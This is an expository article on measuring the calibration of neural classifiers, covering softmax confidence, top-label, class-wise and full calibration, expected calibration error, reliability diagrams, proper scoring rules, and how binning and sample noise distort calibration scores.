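# Calibration of neural classifiers: how to measure it, where it fails, and whether energy-based training improves it

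## What it means for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which output a predicted class and a probability that the prediction is right. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. For example, of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. If only 60 percent are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and if 95 percent are, it is underconfident. The idea comes from weather forecasting and is much older than machine learning.

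### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network for K classes produces K raw scores, one per class, which go by the name of logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the results sum to one. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and toads, and for one picture the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The prediction is "cat", the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is 0.66, the probability of that class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave them unchanged.

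Training adjusts the network to fit a set of labelled examples by reducing the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class, averaged over the examples. The lower that probability, the larger the loss, so the picture above contributes 0.42 to the average if it shows a cat and 2.32 if it shows a toad. In expectation, cross-entropy is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. But a real network learns from a finite set of examples and usually doesn't reach those probabilities, so training with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee calibration. The softmax formula doesn't tie an output of 0.66 to a success rate of 66 percent either, so whether the two agree has to be measured.

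### The formal definition

The definition that most work on neural networks uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where the vertical bar means "given that". Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct.

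Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy for every p, which is a much stronger condition than matching on average. Suppose a classifier gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.65 and the other half 0.95, and is right 80 percent of the time in both halves. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.8, but it is underconfident at 0.65 and overconfident at 0.95.

No real classifier is perfectly calibrated. Even if one were, nobody could confirm it from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and two predictions rarely share the same value. People therefore group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is based on this comparison.

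### Three versions for more than two classes

With two classes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. With three or more, the definition of calibration depends on which probabilities have to be right, and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three versions of calibration. In the definitions, Y is the true class, S is the full list of softmax probabilities, and S_k is the probability given to class k.

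- Top-label calibration, also known as confidence calibration, is the definition above. It concerns the predicted class alone.
- Class-wise calibration takes the classes one at a time: P(Y = k | S_k = q) = q. Among all pictures with a probability of 0.2 for "dog", 20 percent must be dogs, whether or not "dog" was the prediction.
- Full multiclass calibration concerns the entire list: P(Y = k | S = s) = s_k for every class k. Among all pictures with the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70 percent must be cats, 20 percent dogs and 10 percent toads.

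A classifier can pass the top-label test but fail the full one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes, here called A, B and C, in which the classifier produces six different outputs equally often.

| Output for A, B, C | Actual frequency of A, B, C | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 |
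| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row, and the accuracies in the last column average 0.6, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. It is also class-wise calibrated. Class A, for example, has probability 0.1 in two rows, where its actual frequencies are 0.0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. But full calibration fails in all six rows. In each row, the probabilities of at least two classes differ from their actual frequencies, and in four rows the predicted class is one of them. When the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), for instance, class A never occurs. These errors cancel when the rows are pooled.

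The probabilities a classifier assigns to classes other than its top prediction can matter a lot. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two cars whose camera networks both output 0.9 for "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". A sensible driver would respond differently to these two outputs, but a top-label test treats them as identical.

Full calibration implies both class-wise and top-label calibration, but class-wise calibration does not always imply top-label calibration. Accounts that rank the three by strength, with top-label the weakest and full the strongest, are therefore only nearly right. This ranking is common, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives it in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 cases, in which 20 predictions have confidence 0.4 but only seven of them, or 35 percent, are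 correct. The class-wise test misses this shortfall because it groups all cases where a given class has probability 0.4, including those where another class is the top prediction at 0.6. Silva Filho and colleagues call such classifiers rare.

Most papers report top-label calibration, mainly because they have enough data to test it. If every probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, testing top-label calibration takes enough data to fill about ten groups, while testing full calibration with ten classes would take a separate sample for each of 92,378 possible lists of probabilities.

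### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is calibrated. Most users would still prefer one that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99 and is right 95 percent of the time, even though it is not calibrated.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which days will be rainy. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid gave what is now the standard example, a weather forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day. If it rains on three days in ten, the forecaster always gives a 30 percent chance of rain and is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes an equivalent classifier that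 outputs "cat" at 0.7 for every picture in a set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. Its calibration error is zero, even though it misclassifies both dogs and the toad.

That model is also fairly inaccurate, but higher accuracy would not fix the problem. Valdenegro-Toro describes a classifier that gives every input the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If it were right 95 percent of the time, it would assign a confidence of 0.95 to every input, which would not help identify the 5 percent it gets wrong.

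These examples lack discrimination, the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. A classifier discriminates well if its confidence is higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones. Valdenegro-Toro suggests plotting the two sets of confidences separately to see how far they overlap, and summarising their separation with the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is constant and 1 when the two sets are perfectly separated.

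A classifier's confidence can separate correct predictions from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because discrimination depends only on the order of the confidences, while calibration depends on their values. For example, a classifier might have confidence 0.99 on every correct prediction and 0.95 on every wrong one. Discarding every prediction with confidence below 0.97 would remove all the errors. But none of the predictions at 0.95 are correct, whereas calibration would require about 95% of them to be.

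Calibrated forecasters range from the base-rate forecaster to an ideal one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that one can take any feature of the input, work out how often each class occurs for each value of that feature, and use those frequencies as calibrated predictions. A forecaster who knows only the month can be calibrated, and so can one who also knows the air pressure. The second is more useful, but both would get a perfect score on a calibration test.

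### A property of groups, under one distribution

Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one may say 60 percent and the other 30 without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. Knowing that both forecasters are calibrated is not enough to decide which one to believe about tomorrow.

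A single outcome can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a prediction made at 0.7 confidence is either right, which makes the confidence 0.3 too low, or wrong, which makes it 0.7 too high. Ten predictions at 0.7 with seven correct are perfectly calibrated as a set, even though each is off individually. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibrated probabilities can be used to predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. If a calibrated classifier assigns 1,000 patients a 30 percent chance of a disease, a clinic can order about 300 courses of treatment, but it still doesn't know which patients will need them.

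When every case has the same stakes, knowing how many predictions will be correct is enough to predict the total gain or loss. Höltgen shows that when stakes differ, the total is still predictable if the probabilities are calibrated separately within each group of cases with equal stakes. This condition is demanding. A skin-lesion classifier could be overconfident when it clears dangerous lesions and underconfident when it clears harmless ones, and these errors could cancel in the overall figures even though their consequences would not.

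The same cancelling can hide differences between groups of people. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier. Of the people to whom it assigns a risk of 0.6, 60 percent have cancer, but they could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 percent do. The paper calls the resulting error grouping loss and introduces an estimator that puts a lower bound on it. Using this estimator, the paper reports grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, particularly when the data differed from the training data.

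Gopalan and Hu describe a related failure in which the classifier is clearly miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, but there are too few of these patients to change the overall error much. A claim that a classifier is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population. One way to address the failure is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) orders such requirements from ordinary calibration, which averages over all inputs, through calibration within groups, to calibration for each individual input. Only a predictor that outputs the true probability for every input meets the last requirement, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that guarantees for individuals are generally impossible.

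Calibration also depends on the population. The probability in the formal definition refers to a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so a change in that distribution can make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated even if the classifier does not change. The base-rate forecaster's daily 30 percent is calibrated at home, but in a desert town where it rains one day in ten, it is three times the actual rate. Similarly, a calibration result from one hospital's scans applies to a second hospital only to the extent that the patients, the scanners and the frequency of disease are alike. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

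### Why calibration counts as a safety property

People and software use confidence to decide whether to act on a prediction. Guo and colleagues give two examples: a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic system that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Calibration lets a designer translate such a rule into an error rate. Suppose a hospital lets a system act alone on predictions with a confidence of 0.95, expecting 50 mistakes in 1,000. If accuracy at that level is really 80 percent, there will be 200 mistakes, and no one will review them. Gopalan and Hu illustrate the general point with the decision to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, the best policy is to carry it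 whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 percent. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that rule as if the forecast were the true probability, and the average loss will match what the forecast implies. If the forecast is miscalibrated, the best cut-off could be any value.

### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists were checking probability forecasts against outcomes by 1920. A table Hallenbeck published that year, reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide. Rain followed seven of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 percent (23 percent) and eight of the 15 between 40 and 49 percent (53 percent), so the forecasts in the lower band were about right and those in the higher band were somewhat too low. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability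 of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities.

Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who updates daily, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory, since no realistic forecaster would be so confident. The theorem is also a good reason to judge calibration from outcomes rather than from the forecaster's own expectations.

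In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of the time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. That result prompted much research, and Lane counts about ten new calibration metrics a year since then.

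The 2017 finding does not hold for all modern networks. Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters used in LeNet and ResNet). They also found that the type of architecture mattered more than size. However, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) describes general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as consistently poorly calibrated. These models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it is unclear which number to treat as their confidence.

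## Computing calibration: reliability diagrams, expected calibration error and scoring rules

Measuring a classifier's calibration requires labelled examples that were not used to train it. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that most modern classifiers are well calibrated on their training data, but that this does not carry over to new data if there is any overfitting.

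### The procedure

Once the held-out examples are ready, the calculation has five steps.

1. Run the classifier on every example, and record its confidence and whether its prediction was correct.
2. Sort the predictions by confidence into groups, or bins. The usual bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. With ten bins, a prediction at 0.83 goes into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9.
3. Work out the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
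4. Plot accuracy against mean confidence, with one point or bar per bin. This plot is the reliability diagram.
5. Average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE).

Written as a formula, with the sum running over the bins m,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_m is the number in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the gap, so its direction doesn't matter.

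Suppose 1,000 held-out predictions fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 440 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 0.035 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 216 | 0.72 | +0.03 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 120 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.054, so the ECE is 5.4 percentage points. The largest gap is 7 points. Over all 1,000 predictions, the mean confidence is 0.810 and the accuracy is 0.776, a difference of only 3.4 points.

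The overall difference is the smallest of these figures because it keeps the signs of the gaps, so the 200 underconfident predictions offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere (0.035 + 0.009 − 0.010 = 0.034). ECE adds the 0.010 instead of subtracting it. The largest gap doesn't depend on how many predictions are in each bin, so the smaller gaps in the other half of the data don't lower it. ECE is never smaller than the overall difference or larger than the largest gap.

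Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If the two lower groups shared a bin, its mean confidence would be 0.670 and its accuracy 0.672, and the ECE would fall to 3.6 points although the classifier had not changed. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each holds fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is less certain. There is no agreed best number of bins. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 equal-width bins as the usual choice. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, try setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of predictions, which would be about 32 here.

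### Reading the diagram

On a reliability diagram, a perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the points for 0.95 and 0.75 fall below the line and the point for 0.55 falls above it.

Each point should be plotted at its bin's mean confidence. Older diagrams often plot it at the centre of the bin, and Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can make a badly calibrated classifier look perfectly calibrated. In their example, a two-class classifier gives four cases a probability of 0 of being positive, although one of them is positive, and four cases a probability of 1, although only three are positive. With two bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, which equal the actual frequencies. Both points therefore fall on the diagonal,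 even though the predicted probabilities in each bin are off by 25 percentage points.

A reliability diagram also doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so Guo and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how many predictions are calibrated. Many authors therefore add a histogram of the confidences.

Error bars help separate real gaps from chance. A simple method treats the number of correct predictions in a bin like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and computes a 95 percent interval for the accuracy. In the worked example, the intervals are roughly 85 to 91 percent for the first bin, 67 to 77 for the second and 53 to 67 for the third. Only the first interval excludes its bin's mean confidence, so the overconfidence at 0.95 is well established, but the other two gaps could easily be chance. Silva Filho and colleagues note that these intervals are approximate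 because they treat the bins and their mean confidences as fixed. Resampling the predictions many times gives more accurate intervals.

### Maximum, equal-mass and class-wise error

Because ECE is an average, a serious error in a small bin barely affects it. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = max over m of |acc_m − conf_m|

The MCE shows how wrong the confidence can be at its worst, and Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications. Its weakness is that the worst bin may be nearly empty. If the classifier in the example made one more prediction, at confidence 0.65, and got it wrong, that prediction would be alone in its bin, with a gap of 65 points. The MCE would rise from 7 points to 65, while the ECE would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

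Equal-mass ECE, also known as adaptive ECE, sorts the predictions by confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of predictions. Each bin has the same weight, so the error is the plain average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This is useful because neural networks make most of their predictions with high confidence. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, observe that one or two equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE. A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might hold most of a test set, and overconfidence at 0.99 could cancel underconfidence at 0.91. Equal-mass bins would separate the two. This version is suited to measuring how calibration varies across the confidence levels that the classifier uses.

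Both ECE and MCE, as defined so far, concern only the predicted class. Class-wise ECE covers the other probabilities too. For each class k, one bins all the probabilities given to that class, compares each bin's mean probability with the share of its cases that belong to the class, and computes an ECE. The final figure is the average over the K classes:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) × Σ ECE_k

A doctor who wants to use the second and third most likely diagnoses needs a class-wise measure of calibration error. Nixon and colleagues call the version with equal-width bins static calibration error. Their adaptive calibration error is also class-wise but uses equal-mass bins, so "adaptive" error in a paper may be either this class-wise measure or the top-label version.

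Silva Filho and colleagues apply several of these measures to the same 30 predictions over three classes, using five equal-width bins. The top-label ECE is 0.212 and the MCE is 0.30. The class-wise errors are 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202, with a mean of 0.179. The largest class-wise gap, 0.48, comes from seven cases whose mean predicted probability for the first class is 0.77, though two of the seven belong to that class.

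With hundreds of classes, most probabilities are close to zero, and their tiny errors can dominate the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. Anyone who does this needs to report the threshold.

### Scoring rules: NLL and the Brier score

The base-rate forecaster gets a perfect result on every measure above, but not under a scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns each list of predicted probabilities a score based on the actual outcome, without using bins, and the scores are averaged over the test set.

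The two most common are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is cross-entropy under another name, and the Brier score. If p_k is the probability given to class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, their values for one example are

NLL = −log(probability given to the true class)

Brier score = Σ (p_k − y_k)², summed over the classes

For a picture assigned probabilities of 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.10 for "toad", the Brier score is 0.18 if the picture shows a cat and 1.30 if it shows a toad. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the NLL. The Brier score never exceeds 2, but the NLL has no upper limit, and a single example whose true class got a probability of zero makes the average infinite. Some authors halve the Brier score or divide it by the number of classes, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

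Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. To see why his score works, take an event with true probability q and a forecaster who states p. In the simplest form of the score, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected loss is

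q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting an honest probability. With more classes, the same algebra applies to each class.

For the NLL, the expected loss is −Σ q_k log p_k, which one can rewrite as

−Σ q_k log q_k + Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k)

The first sum again depends only on the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

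Some plausible scores lack this property. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, and the true chance of rain is 0.7. Stating 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while stating 1.0 has an expected loss of 0.30, so this score rewards overconfidence. Under the Brier score, the expected losses are 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

The ideal forecast has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores may rank the same pair of flawed forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, so the choice between them matters most when a classifier makes a few such mistakes.

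### Splitting the Brier score into calibration and refinement

The formula for the expected Brier loss also works for groups of predictions. Take all the predictions with the same stated probability p, and let c be the share of them in which the event happened. Their average score is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

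The first part is the calibration error, here with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The second part is the refinement error, which is low when the groups' frequencies are close to 0 or 1, meaning the forecaster has separated the cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits this split to Sanders in 1963. Murphy later expressed the refinement error as the uncertainty of the outcomes minus a term for how well the forecaster discriminates between them. In 2009 Bröcker extended the split to all proper scores, including the NLL.

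In the worked example, the "event" is that the prediction is correct. If every prediction in a bin has exactly the confidence shown, the Brier score is 0.1645, of which 0.0032 is calibration error and 0.1613 is refinement error. The next table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same 1,000 predictions. The predicted classes don't change, so accuracy stays at 77.6 percent.

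| Confidence | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, as above | 0.054 | 0.0032 | 0.1613 | 0.1645 |
| 0.776 for every prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.1738 | 0.1738 |
| 0.99 for 600 predictions (92% correct), 0.70 for 400 (56% correct) | 0.098 | 0.0108 | 0.1427 | 0.1535 |

The constant confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier score is worse than the original's because it doesn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The last row has the best Brier score, despite nearly twice the original ECE, because its confidences separate correct predictions from wrong ones better.

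This kind of trade-off occurs with real networks. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a correction method that earlier work had judged best by class-wise ECE. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without rescaling the results to sum to one. Resin applied it to seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average calibration error, measured class by class, fell by about 85 percent, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1 to 89.0 percent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. Selecting by calibration error alone would have meant choosing a method that more than doubled the number of mistakes. A smoother correction lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-10 by about a quarter and left discrimination intact.

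The opposite trade-off can arise during training. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the NLL, calibration error and refinement error, while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Refinement error reached its minimum after the total loss did, when calibration had already worsened. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that combining several models may similarly improve a proper score while making calibration worse.

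Real classifiers rarely output exactly the same probabilities twice, so the calibration and refinement errors have to be estimated. Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration error equals the largest reduction in loss possible from remapping the classifier's outputs, for example by changing every 0.95 to 0.88. The refinement error is the loss that remains. They therefore fit a simple correction to held-out data and use the fall in loss as an estimate of the calibration error, which avoids the need for bins.

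Ferrer and Ramos argue from the decomposition that proper scores alone should decide which classifier is better, and that calibration measures should serve only to diagnose a system during development, when its designers can still correct it. This is persuasive when correction is possible, since the classifier in the last row of the table already has the lowest Brier score and correction would widen its lead. The argument is weaker when people use the stated confidence uncorrected, since at 0.99 they would expect six mistakes in 600 cases and get 48. This gap cannot be seen from the Brier score alone, so it makes sense to report both kinds of measure, as Silva Filho and colleagues recommend.

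### What to report

A reported calibration error means little without the name of the measure and the number and type of bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computes the calibration error of one set of confidences under five binning rules. The results range from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.156 with twenty. The choice of bins did not change which of the compared methods came out best there, but a difference of 0.02 between papers could come from the bins alone.

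The number of held-out examples, a 95 percent interval and the method used to compute that interval also matter, and the checklist in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes all three. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the measure. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. This interval needs some care for ECE, because the measure is itself biased.

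Accuracy and one proper score complete the list. If the classifiers being compared make different predictions, the proper score should use the probabilities of all the classes. Some papers, including *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), compute a Brier score from confidence and correctness alone, as in the worked example. This works for comparing different confidences in the same predictions. But with 100 equally common classes, a classifier that guessed at random with a confidence of 0.01 would score about 0.01, which is lower, and so better, than most good classifiers achieve. It would score well because it is almost always wrong and its confidence is correspondingly low.

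*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of software that looks for cancer in tissue images from several medical centres, gives a nearly full report of calibration. It includes ECE and MCE with 15 equal-mass bins, and the Brier score with its decomposition. Because ECE depends on the bins, the study also reports a calibration slope, which is found by fitting a curve to the predictions without binning them. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one indicates overconfidence. The study computes calibration separately for each held-out portion of the data and then averages the results. Cancer is more common in some portions than in others, and pooling them would let overestimates in one cancel underestimates in another.

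## How calibration scores mislead, and how to check them

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a reported expected calibration error (ECE) can be too low or too high. Sorting predictions into bins hides some miscalibration, which lowers the estimate, so even a badly miscalibrated classifier can have an ECE of zero. Measuring each bin's accuracy on a finite sample adds noise, which raises the estimate and can put it well above zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

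### Errors that cancel

Suppose a bin holds two equally large groups of predictions, all with confidence 0.9. One group is always right and the other is right 80 percent of the time. The bin's accuracy is 0.9, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would not separate the groups, because their confidences are identical. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe this problem as grouping loss.

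If the confidences differ slightly, at 0.89 for the group that is always right and 0.91 for the other, both are off by 11 points. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.9 separates the groups, so the ECE is 11 points. With 15 bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.87 to 0.93, so the ECE is zero.

Nixon and colleagues give a more extreme case with 1,000 predictions on a two-class problem. The classifier is wrong on all 450 predictions at confidence 0.52 and right on all 550 at 0.58. With ten bins, all the predictions share one bin, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Without binning it would be 0.465.

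In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. They also prove that for any choice of bins, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They then tested an image classifier with 64.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, by correcting its confidences on some images and measuring the remaining error on 25,000 others. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it to be at least twice that. Such comparisons need some caution, because noise also raises the measured error as the number of bins grows.

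### The noise floor

Take a perfectly calibrated classifier with an accuracy near 0.8, and compute its ECE on 1,000 cases with 20 equal-mass bins. Each bin holds 50 predictions. If correct predictions vary like coin tosses, as in the error bars of the previous section, the standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

ECE uses the absolute size of the gap. For a bell-shaped error, the average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, which gives 0.045. All the bins have the same expected gap, so the expected ECE is 4.5 points even though the true error is zero. With n cases, B equal-mass bins and accuracy a in each bin, the general formula is

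noise floor ≈ 0.80 × √(a(1 − a)B / n)

With 10,000 cases the floor falls to 1.4 points, and reaching half a point would take about 81,000. Using fewer bins also lowers the floor, to 2.3 points with five bins and 1,000 cases, but wider bins leave more room for errors to cancel. In the three-bin example of the previous section, the floor is about 1.5 points, so most of the measured 5.4 points was real.

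The next table is for a classifier whose true miscalibration is the same in every bin, again with 20 bins and an accuracy of 0.8.

| True error (points) | Expected ECE, 1,000 cases | Expected ECE, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

Noise is about as likely to shrink a large true gap as to enlarge it, so the effects average out, but when the true gap is zero, noise in either direction counts as error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead people to choose the wrong correction method. On 1,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE between 3 and 6 points about 95 percent of the time, and a classifier with a true error of 2 points would usually land in the same range.

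The floor also depends on accuracy. With 1,000 cases and 20 bins, it is 5.6 points at an accuracy of 0.5 but 2.5 points at 0.95, so a more accurate classifier can look better calibrated when it isn't. Minderer and colleagues add that the bias is smaller when confidence is higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones, which also favours better classifiers. They compared a family of image classifiers on ImageNet after temperature scaling, a correction that divides all logits by one fitted number. ECE rose or fell almost linearly with the error rate, depending on the number of bins.

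### Small changes that cause large jumps

Consider two equally likely cases, one with label 0 and one with label 1. A classifier that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 in both cases is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.49 to the first case and 0.51 to the second, each probability applies to only one case, whose label is certain. Each prediction is then 0.49 away from the label, so changing the predictions by only 0.01 raises the ECE from 0 to 0.49.

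Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use this example to argue that ECE is a poor measure of how far a classifier is from calibrated. Binning doesn't reliably solve the problem, because an odd number of equal-width bins puts 0.49 and 0.51 together and gives an error of zero, while an even number separates them and gives 0.49. Neural networks are exposed to this problem because they rarely output the same probability twice.

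The jump also means that estimating the unbinned error of a network with continuous outputs requires an assumption, usually that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. Measuring accuracy at exactly 0.4917, for example, requires several cases with that output. According to *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), data alone can certify a low ECE only for classifiers whose outputs are constant over whole ranges, which excludes most standard models.

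### Rankings that depend on the measure

The top-label ECE uses only the highest probability in each prediction. Suppose a classifier gives every picture the probabilities 0.70 for "cat", 0.29 for "dog" and 0.01 for "toad", while the actual shares are 0.70, 0.01 and 0.29. Its ECE is zero, but its class-wise error is 18.7 points. Its NLL is 1.60, while predicting the actual shares would give 0.65.

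The choice of calibration measure can change which method appears best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight correction methods to the same network on CIFAR-10 and ranked them with 32 variants of calibration error. Six of the eight came first under at least one variant. Temperature scaling ranked first by ordinary ECE but fell to third when they computed ECE separately for each predicted class. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. A version that does this separately for each class rose from sixth to first with the same change in measure.

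Changing only the number of bins also changed how the methods ranked. Nixon and colleagues ranked them using between 10 and 50 bins and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement averaged 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equal-mass bins.

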